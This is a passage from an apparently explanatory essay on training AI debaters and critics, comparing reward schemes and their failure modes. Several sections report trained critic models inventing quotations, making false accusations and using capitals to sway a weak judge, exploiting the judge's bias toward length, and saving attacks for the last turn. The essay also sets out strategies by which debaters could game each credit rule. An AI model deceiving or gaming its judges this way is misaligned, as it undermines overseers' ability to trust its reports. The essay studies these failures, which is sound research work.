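To check whether both sides kept learning, Kenton and colleagues also paired versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training. Alice stopped clearly improving after about 40% of training and Bob after about 25%. The researchers saw no clear cycles in which one side forgot how to beat an old strategy, which slightly eases the worry that honest debaters might forget how to defend themselves.

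### Rebuttals and weak judges

In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, giving Alice a rebuttal did not help. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem alone. The weakened judge's verdicts were least reliable without a critic, more reliable with a critique, and most reliable with a critique and a rebuttal. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched accuracy under the standard judge without a rebuttal.

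Bob behaved much worse in front of the weakened judge. He made up quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and put his accusations in bold and capitals. When his objections were valid, they were nearly always about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed when there was no rebuttal.

Adding the rebuttal did not make Bob more honest. His critiques were much the same, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations of her own. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics and decided more accurately. Bob's behavior goes against the simple prediction that giving Alice a chance to reply will teach him to stop making false objections. Perhaps Alice's replies were often not good enough. Bob may also have had no better option, since conceding would have earned him even less than a bluff that Alice exposed.

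One published exchange from this set-up comes close to the running example. Alice correctly solved a pair of equations. Bob told the judge to look closely at how she had calculated a derivative, which he called crucial to the argument, but he didn't name an error. Alice replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the weakened judge ruled for her. Kenton and colleagues present this as a rebuttal that resolves a critique. However, Alice got her answer by substituting one equation into the other and didn't need the derivative, so the reply Bob drew out was true but irrelevant to the answer. In a short opinion, the judge checks the answer without mentioning the rebuttal.

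Kenton and colleagues found that the opening solutions improved when the weakened judge also read a rebuttal. This is encouraging because they would keep only the opening after training. The openings could have become worse instead, since Alice might save explanations for the rebuttal, which shares the opening's reward.

In an earlier training experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found little sign that replies mattered. They trained a small Llama model to debate questions about short stories. The judge could see only the passages the debaters quoted. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in that debater's side at the end of the debate. To estimate this reward, they sampled two versions of each speech, let the debate continue from both, and averaged the results. A speech could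 therefore earn credit for everything that followed it, including the opponent's replies.

Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points and led the debaters to quote 96% more words. But the judge was nearly as accurate when it read two advocates who had never seen each other's arguments (75%, compared with 77% for debate). One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, also produced verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates. The debaters had apparently learned to supply more evidence but not how to draw it out of each other. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that rebuttals made no measurable difference in their tests on untrained debaters.

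Each debater in the reading experiment had to defend an assigned answer, and one of the answers was always wrong. So the experiment can't show whether a debater who is free to agree would learn to make false objections.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

Kenton and colleagues obtained their main results only after they limited the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, Bob won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards long answers, and Bob had learned to exploit this.

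Bob also has the advantage of replying second. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work that he can tailor his critique to Alice's solution, while Alice has to write one that will survive whatever critique he chooses.

The collapse probably happened because Alice's reward stopped depending on whether the solution was correct. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. A correct solution then earns 0.50 more on average. If false objections cut these rates to 40% and 10%, the judge rejects most correct solutions, but a correct one still earns 0.30 more on average, so Alice can still learn from the difference. If Bob wins nearly every time, both rates approach zero, and so does the difference between them.

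The remedy was to limit Bob's arguments to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to the excess. Bob could still reason privately at any length. Runs reached similar peaks under all three limits, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. The limit also applied to rebuttals but not to Alice's opening solution. This imbalance could help with the problem of room in the opening, since Alice can answer several possible objections in advance while Bob has space to develop only one.

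A 150-word limit that stops Bob from overwhelming the judge with bad arguments may also stop him from making a good one, because some real flaws take longer to explain, especially to a judge who couldn't have solved the problem. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an important unsolved problem and think that, with current models and methods, a critic trained without restrictions will hack the judge by default.

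### Rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the truth

Bob's rewards levelled off early, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether he could do better with a different reward. They froze the model that wrote Alice's solutions and trained only Bob, this time using the answer key. In one version, they rewarded Bob for correctly saying whether a solution was right. He learned to do this reasonably well, so the model could tell right solutions from wrong ones.

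In the other version, Bob earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, so he had to support Alice's solution when it was right and refute it when it was wrong. Rewarding Bob for the judge's accuracy was the closest any of these experiments came to the counterfactual credit described earlier. But Bob was commenting on finished solutions, so he had no reply to draw out.

Bob improved, but slowly. Kenton and colleagues did not establish why, and suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn or too noisy. Both would weaken the signal. If the judge mostly sticks to its first opinion, good and bad critiques earn nearly the same reward. The votes also vary by chance. When the judge is evenly divided, the average of eight votes has a standard deviation of

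$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{8}}\approx 0.18$$

If one critique raises the chance of a correct vote by 0.05 more than another, it takes about 100 samples of each to make the difference twice its standard error. This is only an illustration, since training pools information across many problems and the true effect size is unknown.

The task was also harder than ordinary debate. Bob only has to make the judge doubt Alice to win a debate, and he can exploit any weakness in the judge to do it. To be rewarded for the truth, he has to get the judge to accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones, even when the judge can't follow the mathematics. The result therefore casts some doubt on how quickly counterfactual credit could train Bob to make useful objections. If his objection drew a reply from Alice, his reward would be noisier still, because it would also depend on how well she happened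 to answer.

### An experiment in which false objections won

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters with a similar set of comparisons. The solver in Wells and colleagues' study also became more accurate, and with a weak judge its accuracy ended up between that of a solver trained without a critic and that of one trained on true answers. But the judge became much worse at judging solutions, because it increasingly rejected correct ones.

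The cause was the critic, which had learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotive terms. It would insist, for instance, that a correct solution was incomplete and not sufficient as a proof. Wells and colleagues call these spurious critiques. In their longer format, the solver could reply to the first critique, but the critic spoke last. It learned to agree at first that the solution seemed correct and to attack it only in its final turn, when the solver could no longer answer.

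The solver could keep improving because its training used the difference between each attempt's reward and the average reward for eight attempts at the same problem. A critic that lowered every reward equally would therefore not affect the solver's training. Right solutions apparently still earned higher rewards than wrong ones.

Several differences in set-up could explain why the judge held up in one experiment and not in the other.

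| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough to leave the starting model much to learn | Mostly within the starting model's ability |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reasoning at length | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the debaters |
| Private reasoning | No limit reported | Up to 768 tokens |
| Critic's visible turn | 50–150 words | Up to 768 tokens |
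| Last speaker | Critic, or solver if there is a rebuttal | Critic |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. If the model can already solve most of them, the critic mostly sees correct solutions, which have no real flaws to point out. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic that attacks only the wrong ones can win at most 5% of debates, and it could win the rest only by misleading the judge. At 75%, close to the peak accuracy in the Gemini experiment, honest criticism could win up to a quarter of debates. The limit on private reasoning also makes honest criticism harder, because it leaves the critic little room to search for a real flaw.

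The judge's ability probably matters at least as much. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their own judge, their critic also turned to bluffing, even though the problems were the same and a word limit was still in place. Wells and colleagues tried a stronger judge, which delayed the spurious critiques but did not prevent them.

Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also had it in the main Gemini experiment, but there he was limited to 150 words and faced a judge that checked the solution step by step. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, and Wells and colleagues report one random seed for each set-up, so the relative importance of the features is uncertain.

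### Which false objections survive

These experiments show that verdict-only reward produces wrong objections, even from a critic instructed to be honest. But it tends to favour the least useful ones. Suppose Bob tries three false objections to the same correct solution. Alice answers the first with a fact the judge had missed, and Bob's reward is 0.10. She answers the second badly, and his reward is 0.55. He makes the third after her last turn, so she can't answer it, and his reward is again 0.55. Training makes objections like the second and third more common, although only the first informed the judge.

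The clearest case is the critic that saved its attack for the final turn, since it could have drawn out a reply but learned not to. When there was no rebuttal, the invented quotations fit the same pattern, because the weakened judge couldn't expose them and Alice had no chance to. The critic that kept bluffing when Alice could reply is a partial exception. Some of its false objections may have drawn out useful explanations, and the judge decided better with the rebuttal. But Kenton and colleagues did not measure how often a reply gave the judge new information, and a reply that does nothing more than expose a made-up quotation only undoes the harm the quotation did.

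One response is to accept all this. Only Alice's opening solution is kept after training, so Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of guilt, and say that his lying would not mean the method had failed. Another of their results supports this view. When they instructed Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, yet Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

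That defence is reasonable for mathematical accuracy, but the model that writes Alice's solutions has also had practice making up quotations. Users might worry that this affects the model's honesty in other tasks, which the experiment did not test.

A designer could instead reward only objections that turn out to be true. *RLAC* (2025) does this by having the critic propose a specific test, such as an input on which a program might fail. An external checker runs the test, and the critic is rewarded only if the program fails. Bob would get no reward for the empty-list objection. Wells and colleagues suggest a version without an external checker, in which the critic is heavily penalised if the solver can show that a critique is spurious. This should discourage bluffs that Alice can expose. But it would also penalise Bob most reliably when Alice has a good answer, which is when his mistake would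 have helped the judge.

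## What critics learn when they are paid for the replies they elicit

In debate, Bob loses reward when his objection leads Alice to defend a right answer well. Researchers who train critics for other purposes usually remove this conflict. Their critic comments on an answer, the model that wrote the answer revises it, and the critic gets more reward for a better revision. These experiments come closest to directly testing what happens when a move is rewarded for the reply it draws out.

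### The revision loop

A model called the actor writes an answer $y$ to a question. The critic reads both and writes a comment. The actor then writes a revised answer $y'$, which a program usually grades against a known right answer or a set of tests. The critic's reward depends on that grade. Most of these experiments train only the critic.

If Bob and Alice worked this way, Alice would have no side to defend and could change her answer. Bob would gain when she got it right, and he would have no judge to mislead. He could still do harm by talking her out of a right answer.

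The program grades only the answer, so it gives no credit for a reply like Alice's, which explains an answer that was already right. The loop mainly rewards comments that lead the actor to repair a wrong answer, so it tests only part of what makes Bob's objection useful.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic called CTRL for programming problems. Its reward was 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The critic and the actor started as the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers had the model write critiques while it could see the test results, then trained the critic to write similar critiques without them. The table shows results on a set of competition problems, as shares of the whole set.

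| Critic | Right after revision | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Trained by imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Then rewarded for the revision | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

Only 7.88% of the programs were initially correct, and revisions guided by the imitation-trained critic broke more than a third of those. Rewarding the critic based on the revision cut that share to about a ninth and helped fix more of the incorrect programs. After five rounds of critique and revision, 16.24% of the programs were correct.

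The reward is a noisy signal of a critique's quality because a good critique earns no reward if the actor model botches the revision. Xie and colleagues first tried a standard algorithm in which a second network learns to predict the reward, but its estimates of critique quality were too noisy and training was unstable. They switched to comparing several critiques of the same program, much as Kenton and colleagues did with Bob's.

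### Over-cautious and over-aggressive critics

A critic can earn this kind of reward without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, compared three reward formulas on grade-school mathematics, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They had already trained the actor to revise faithfully in line with the critique, so a bad comment could easily do damage. Each formula depends only on whether the answer was right before and after the comment:

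| Change in the answer | $r_{\text{refine}}$ | $r_{\Delta}$ | $r_{\text{correction}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right and kept | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong and still wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Critics trained on $r_{\text{refine}}$ or $r_{\Delta}$ became over-cautious. They encouraged the actor to keep its answers, so they spoiled fewer right answers but hardly got better at fixing wrong ones. The critic trained on $r_{\text{correction}}$ became over-aggressive. It fixed more wrong answers but also kept pushing the actor to change right ones.

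It makes sense that $r_{\text{refine}}$ and $r_{\Delta}$ produced the same fault. They differ only by a baseline (whether the original answer was right), so on average they reward the same behaviour.

Some arithmetic helps to explain why $r_{\text{correction}}$ had the opposite effect. Suppose the critic thinks the answer is right with probability $p$. If it presses for a change, a wrong answer gets fixed with probability $f$ and a right one gets spoiled with probability $s$. If it approves, nothing changes. Pressing for a change then raises the expected reward when

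$$(1-p)\,f > w\,p\,s$$

where $w$ is the cost of spoiling a right answer relative to the gain from fixing a wrong one. It is 1 for $r_{\text{refine}}$ and $r_{\Delta}$, and 0.2 for $r_{\text{correction}}$. The actor in this set-up got about two thirds of such problems right by itself. If the critic can't tell which ones, and $f$ and $s$ are equal, then with $w = 1$ it should approve everything, and with $w = 0.2$ it should challenge everything.

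A critic that could tell right answers from wrong ones would challenge only the wrong ones and do well under all three formulas. But none of the formulas reliably produced such a critic. Xi and colleagues tracked the critic's own verdicts during training and found that accuracy improved on either the right answers or the wrong ones and fell on the others. They suggest this happened because the reward was based entirely on the actor's revision, not on whether the critic's verdict was correct.

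CTRL shows a milder version of the same shift. During reinforcement learning, its critic's F1 score for recognising failing programs rose from 41.3 to 45.0, while its score for recognising passing ones fell from 95.5 to 93.2. The average rose slightly, so a critic rewarded only for revisions doesn't always get worse at telling passing programs from failing ones. CTRL's critic was also ten times larger and had already been trained on critiques written with the test results in view.

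### Rewarding the verdict as well

*Critique-RL* remedies this by training the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the revision. In the second, it earns $r_{\text{refine}}$, plus 0.2 if its verdict is correct, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic.

On three mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter actor averaged 61.6% without a critic, 66.7% with a critic trained by the CTRL method, which rewards only the revision, and 70.6% with the two-stage critic. The headline gain of 9 points is over having no critic, and the gain over the CTRL critic is about 4 points. The two-stage method improved the critic's verdicts more than the actor's scores. On the test that was hardest for the actor, the two-stage critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for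 the CTRL critic's.

Further experiments on the smaller model show that rewarding only revisions can make a critic's verdicts less accurate. When Xi and colleagues removed the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage, verdict accuracy on one test fell from 68.2% after the first stage to 61.6% at the end of the second. Replacing $r_{\text{refine}}$ with either of the other formulas while keeping the verdict reward did less harm, lowering the actor's accuracy by at most 0.9 points on one test and 2.8 on another.

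Conversely, a critic can give accurate verdicts but advice that barely helps. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang et al., 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen critic by imitation, which raised the share of solutions to competition problems it judged correctly from 51.8% to 80.6%. Yet after revision the actor got 15.0% of the problems right with the trained critic and 14.5% with the untrained one. The trained critic often pointed to an error without saying how to correct it, and sometimes reached the right verdict through poor reasoning.

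Their solution was a double reward:

$$R = R_j + \lambda R_r$$

The judgement reward $R_j$ is 1 if the critic's verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. The revision reward $R_r$ is the share of eight revised solutions that are correct, but the critic receives it only if the original solution was wrong and the critic said so. A critic that objects to a correct solution therefore gets no reward, however many of the revisions are correct. To save computation, Tang and colleagues began with $\lambda = 0$ and later raised it to 1.

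| Critic's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Judgement reward throughout | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Judgement reward, then both | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the judgement reward, partly because the actor revised only the solutions that the critic called wrong, so better verdicts helped directly. The revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points. With a stronger reasoning model, the final phase with both rewards raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered it on the other two tests.

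Accuracy and helpfulness are thus partly separate skills, and training on one can fail to improve the other. But they don't seem to be fundamentally opposed. When Xi and colleagues told the system which answers were wrong, so that the critic only had to give advice, their two-stage critic still led to better revisions than critics rewarded for revisions alone, apparently because learning to judge answers had also improved its advice.

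### Rewarding better answers instead of right ones

An answer key is no help with a summary or a conversation. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, therefore rewarded the critic according to a judge model's preference. They define the critique utility of a comment $c$ as the probability that the judge prefers a revision based on it to the original answer, and estimate it from $M$ sampled revisions:

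$$\text{CU}(c) = P(y' \succ y) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\text{PS}(y'_j, y)$$

The preference score PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. Yu and colleagues sampled five revisions for each comment and had the judge compare each revision with the original in both orders, to cancel any bias towards whichever answer came first.

Critics are more commonly trained on which of two critiques a judge prefers than on utility. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama critic, average utility over five kinds of task was 75.8 out of 100 without further training, 72.9 after training on preferred critiques, and 84.3 after training on utility. The improvement also appeared on questions with known answers, where the judge's preferences couldn't affect the result. On a competition mathematics test, accuracy after revision was 25.4% with the untrained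 critic, 21.9% with the one trained on preferred critiques, and 32.3% with the one trained on utility.

The utility scores overstate the critic's contribution because they compare the revision with the original answer rather than with the actor's second attempt without a critique. Revisions made without a critique scored 72.6, so the best critic added about 12 points. The overstatement doesn't distort training, because adding the missing comparison would only change the baseline.

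Unlike a reward based on an answer key, critique utility could reward Bob's false objection to a right answer. Suppose Alice writes five revisions of her answer in response to the objection. In four, she adds an explanation of the guard clause, and the judge prefers the revision. In the fifth, she tries to fix a function that wasn't broken, and the judge prefers the original. Bob's objection therefore has a utility of 0.8. If he had approved of her answer and she had left it alone, every comparison would have been a tie, and the utility would have been 0.5.

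Yu and colleagues also asked people to compare the critiques and the resulting revisions separately. Raters preferred the utility-trained critic's comments to those of the critic trained on preferred critiques by 38.0% to 29.5%, with the rest tied. They preferred the revisions based on its comments by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27.0%. On question answering, they preferred the comments of the critic trained on preferred critiques but the revisions based on the utility-trained critic's comments, though there were only 40 answers for each kind of task. The critic trained on preferred critiques tended to analyze more thoroughly but make vaguer suggestions.

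### Credit that depends on who replies

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly the difference between a critique that looks good and one that is useful. The study varied the critic and the reviser one at a time on 1,000 creative writing tasks. A judge model scored each critique on its own, then scored how closely the revision followed it. A separate evaluator scored how much the writing improved. The table gives the range of changes, on ten-point scales, across several pairs of models.

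| Change | Quality of the critique | How closely the revision followed it | Improvement in the writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same reviser | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger reviser, same critique | Unchanged | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

The larger critics' critiques scored higher every time, but the revisions hardly improved. In one case, the smaller of two critics suggested adding a rival to a martial-arts story and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the actor did most of what it asked. The larger critic proposed redesigning the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending together. Its critique scored 9.00, compared with 8.33 for the smaller critic's, but the actor adopted only isolated pieces of it. The score for following the critique was 3.50, compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic's.

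A critic's credit for an elicited reply therefore depends partly on the model that replies, as it did for Bob's objection. To compare two critics by this credit, a designer would have to give them the same reviser. Credit measured with an early version of Alice would also go out of date as she learned.

Training on this kind of credit adapts the critic to the actor it trains with. Kim and colleagues trained three copies of one critic, each with a different actor, then used each copy's critiques to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen actor. The critic that had trained with that actor raised its writing score by 3.63 points out of 100. Critics that had trained with a smaller Qwen actor and a small Llama actor raised it by 2.75 and 2.29 points. Both did worse than a larger, 120-billion-parameter model with no training as a critic, which raised it by 3.08.

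CTRL's results with a new program-writing model were similarly uneven. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, one round with the CTRL critic raised accuracy on the competition problems from 20.6% to 23.0%. On a second set of problems, GPT-4o reached 33.4% with that critic and 35.4% with the untrained Qwen critic.

Self-play debate should suffer less from this, because Alice and Bob learn together. Kim and colleagues found some benefit from doing the same in the revision loop. Alternating between training the critic and the actor for three rounds brought the writing score to 76.7, compared with 76.0 when they trained each once.

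### Training the model that replies

A designer can also train the reviser to respond well to criticism. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this on science questions by rewarding the model that answers the criticism. The criticism comes from fixed templates that challenge the model's answer, ask it to check the answer, or support the answer. The model gains 1.0 for correcting an error and 0.6 for keeping a right answer. It loses 1.0 for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for staying wrong.

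These numbers make the model more careful with right answers than a plain reward for the final answer would. Abandoning a right answer instead of keeping it lowers the reward by 1.6, while correcting a wrong one instead of leaving it raises the reward by 1.1, so $w$ in the earlier formula is about 1.45. The results below are averages over three tests for a 9-billion-parameter model. Each row adds something to the one above, except that the four-outcome reward replaces the final-answer reward.

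| Training | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Separate rewards for the four outcomes | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
| Weights adjusted to the values above | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| More emphasis on the reply | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| Separate model chooses the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

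Rewarding only the final answer made the model change both wrong answers to right and right answers to wrong more often, and the two effects cancelled out. Distinguishing the four outcomes in the reward (right or wrong before the exchange, right or wrong after) led the model to correct more errors and spoil fewer right answers. In the last step, a separately trained model reads the exchange and gives the final answer. This step accounts for about a quarter of the total gain, and it increased both corrections and spoiled answers.

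The templates contain no information about the question, and a challenge to a right answer is a false objection. The corrections therefore came from the model re-examining its own work, which suggests that an uninformed objection can draw out a better answer. But the reward doesn't require the model to explain anything. If Alice learned from it, she could earn the full 0.6 by answering Bob's false objection with a repeated claim that the function works, without mentioning the guard clause.

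### Would any of these rewards pay for a false criticism?

*ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic to help another model detect sarcasm in captioned pictures. As with $r_{\Delta}$, the critic gets 1 when its feedback leads the model to correct a wrong label, −1 when it leads the model to change a correct label to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The critic also gains or loses up to 1 depending on how well its score for the draft matches the draft's correctness.

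The table gives Bob's reward in two cases where his criticism is false. In the running example, Alice is right, and she keeps her answer and explains the guard clause. In a variation, the function handles the empty list but fails on negative numbers. Bob complains about the empty list, and while checking, Alice notices the real fault and repairs it. The rewards apply if every revision goes as described, and they leave out terms for format and drift. For critique utility, they also depend on the judge preferring the fuller explanation and the repaired function.

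| Reward | Alice is right and Bob objects | Alice is right and Bob approves | Alice is wrong and Bob names the wrong fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, or $r_{\text{refine}}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $r_{\Delta}$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Critique-RL*, second stage | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| RefCritic, with $\lambda = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ProCrit | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Critique utility | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only critique utility gives Bob more for objecting to a correct answer than for approving it. The rewards that include a verdict give him less for objecting, and the remaining two give him the same either way. But Bob gets full marks under every reward in the table when he correctly says the function is broken but gives the wrong reason, because the verdict terms score only whether he says there is a fault.

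The researchers mostly regard false criticism as a fault, even when it works. Xi and colleagues, like Tang and colleagues, treat objecting to a right answer as a failure of judgement that the reward should correct. Yu and colleagues come closest to accepting it, since they see an advantage in not having to assess the critique itself. But they don't defend false critiques, and they count their critic's accuracy among its strengths.

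Two groups also check the criticism itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) use a weak model's critiques to train a stronger one. They keep a critique only if the revised answer is right and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance, because checking only the revised answer could let through critiques that are vague, irrelevant or "not actually responsible for the improvement". Kim and colleagues have a judge read the task, the original answer, the critique and the revision. The judge gives a high score only if the critique identifies a real weakness, the actor follows the critique, and the part it criticised improves. Bob's complaint about the empty list would get a low score from this judge in both cases.

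These checks combine two different concerns. One is that the actor would have improved its answer anyway. That adds noise but doesn't systematically favour bad critiques, because it raises the reward for every critique of the same answer about equally. The other is that a false critique caused the improvement, as when Bob's complaint leads Alice to the real fault. Withholding credit then needs a different justification, such as a general preference for honest critics or evidence that true criticism works better.

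There is some evidence that requiring criticism to be true improves revisions, though the difference is small. In the writing experiments, revisions raised scores by 2.11 points out of 100 with a critic rewarded only for the outcome, and by 2.78 with one trained on the combined score. After the researchers trained actors on the two critics' revisions, the gap shrank to 0.33. The combined score also checks whether the actor follows the critique, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of requiring the criticism to be true.

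Kim and colleagues also gave the actor critiques written for other answers. The writing improved by 0.55 points, less than the 0.97 it gained from a second attempt with no critique. Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. On difficult science questions, the strong model found the right answer in at least one of four attempts 68.2% of the time with these critiques and 74.8% without a critic. On a test of following instructions, it scored 81.6% with this kind of critique and 72.3% without a critic, but the model without a critic had no chance to revise, so the second attempt may explain the gain. Most of these critiques probably fit the answer being revised poorly, whereas Bob's objection is false but specific to Alice's function.

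## How debaters could exploit each credit rule

Critics rewarded for revisions became over-cautious under some formulas and over-aggressive under another. Debaters would adapt to a credit rule in the same way, so a rule that assigns credit fairly in a finished debate may still encourage bad habits in later ones.

Four strategies are worth trying against every rule. Alice can withhold a clarification until Bob objects. Bob can raise objections he knows to be false, or split one objection into several. The two can also cooperate, which is easiest when one model plays both sides. The table shows the reward without and with each strategy, assuming Alice is right and answers every objection well.

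| Strategy | Verdict-only reward | Counterfactual credit | Shapley value | Marking each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice waits for Bob's objection before explaining | 0.90 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.40 to 0.325 | 1 to 2 |
| Bob makes a false objection instead of staying silent | 0.40 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.075 | 0 to −1 |
| Bob splits that objection into two halves | 0.10 to 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.075 to 0.125 | −1 to 0 |
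| Alice waits and Bob objects (joint reward) | 1 to 1 | 0.40 to 1.15 | 0.40 to 0.40 | 1 to 1 |

To isolate the effect of timing, these figures assume that an opening that explains the guard clause takes the judge to 0.90, not the 0.85 used earlier. Counterfactual credit here compares each move with silence and adds up a debater's credits. The Shapley value treats the moves as players and values them by replay. A true step earns 1 point and a false one loses 1.

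### Withholding a clarification

If Alice explains the guard clause at once, her opening earns 0.40 in counterfactual credit. If she waits for the objection, her two moves earn the 0.40 and 0.45 worked out earlier. Waiting more than doubles her reward, even though she tells the judge nothing extra and the judge ends at 0.90 either way.

She takes a risk by waiting, because Bob might stay silent and leave her with 0.10. If he objects with probability $x$, waiting earns her $0.10 + 0.75x$ on average, which is more than 0.40 when $x$ is above 0.40. Bob will usually object, because he earns 0.30 for doing so.

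The Shapley value removes this temptation. Waiting lowers Alice's share from 0.40 to 0.325, because Bob's objection is credited with the other 0.075. Under verdict-only reward, she gets 0.90 either way if Bob is certain to object, and less for waiting if he isn't. If a full opening reaches only 0.85, waiting gives her more when Bob objects more than five times in six, but he won't object that often under this rule if he expects a good answer. Under step marking, she gets two points for waiting instead of one if the marker scores each turn as a single step.

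Economists have studied the same temptation in prediction markets. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, analyse a game in which Alice can move a public forecast, then Bob can, then Alice again. Once the outcome $W$ is known, a trader who moved the forecast from $p$ to $p'$ receives

$$\log p'(W) - \log p(W)$$

On average, this equals the amount by which the trader's information reduces uncertainty about the outcome, given what is already public. So Alice should speak first if her information is worth more before Bob's than after it. That is true when their pieces of information are substitutes, meaning independent once the outcome is fixed, like two noisy readings of the same thing, but not when they are complements. Suppose each flips a fair coin in private and the question is whether the coins differ. Whoever speaks first leaves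 the forecast at one half and earns nothing, so whoever speaks second settles the question and earns everything. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that when information is complementary in a strict and strong sense, traders delay in every equilibrium.

Alice's explanation behaves like a complement to Bob's objection, since it moves the judge by 0.30 before the objection and by 0.45 after it. Under the market's logarithmic payment, she would earn 0.59 by explaining at once and 0.88 by waiting. But Bob would lose 0.29 for pushing the forecast away from the truth, the same amount Alice gains by waiting, so he won't help her if he cares only about his own payment. These markets also pay according to the true outcome, which a judge's verdict only approximates. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that traders may hide information but not misreport it, and a false objection breaks that assumption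 while creating the doubt that makes the reply valuable.

### Objections known to be false

Bob's original mistake was innocent. A trained Bob might notice the guard clause, see that Alice hasn't mentioned it, and still claim that the function fails on the empty list.

Counterfactual credit gives Bob 0.30 for this deliberate falsehood. If Alice's function had really been broken, a true objection would have raised the judge's probability for the truth from 0.40 to 0.55 and given him 0.15, half as much. The Shapley value gives him 0.075 in either case. These numbers are illustrative, but the cause is general. Both rules credit Bob according to how much Alice left out, which has little to do with whether he is telling the truth.

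Verdict-only reward has the opposite flaw, since a false objection earns reward only when Alice fails to answer it. The spurious critiques that appeared in training show that this can be enough to encourage false objections.

Step marking is the only one of the four rules that directly penalises false objections. If the marker recognises a false objection with probability $d$, Bob's expected score is $1-2d$, so he gains by lying whenever the marker misses more than half of his lies. This could plausibly happen. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 49 critiques labelled by hand and asked models whether each was sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49%. Agreement rose to 92% and 86% when the models instead compared the main points of each critique with those of a person's critique of the same material,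 but a debate judge would rarely have such a reference.

The same study shows why a correct verdict is poor evidence of honest criticism. Models had to choose the better of two responses and explain their choice. Judged against human critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasons were flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's in 44%. Some of the reasons were false, and others were quibbles that missed the main fault. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of possible answers, since a model choosing between two will often be right by luck. Deciding whether Alice is right also means choosing between two answers, so a correct verdict there could be luck too.

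### Splitting one objection into several

Suppose Bob splits his objection into two halves that work only together. In one half he points out that the code reads the first item of the list, and in the other he concludes that the code fails on an empty list. Neither half alone worries the judge or prompts Alice to reply.

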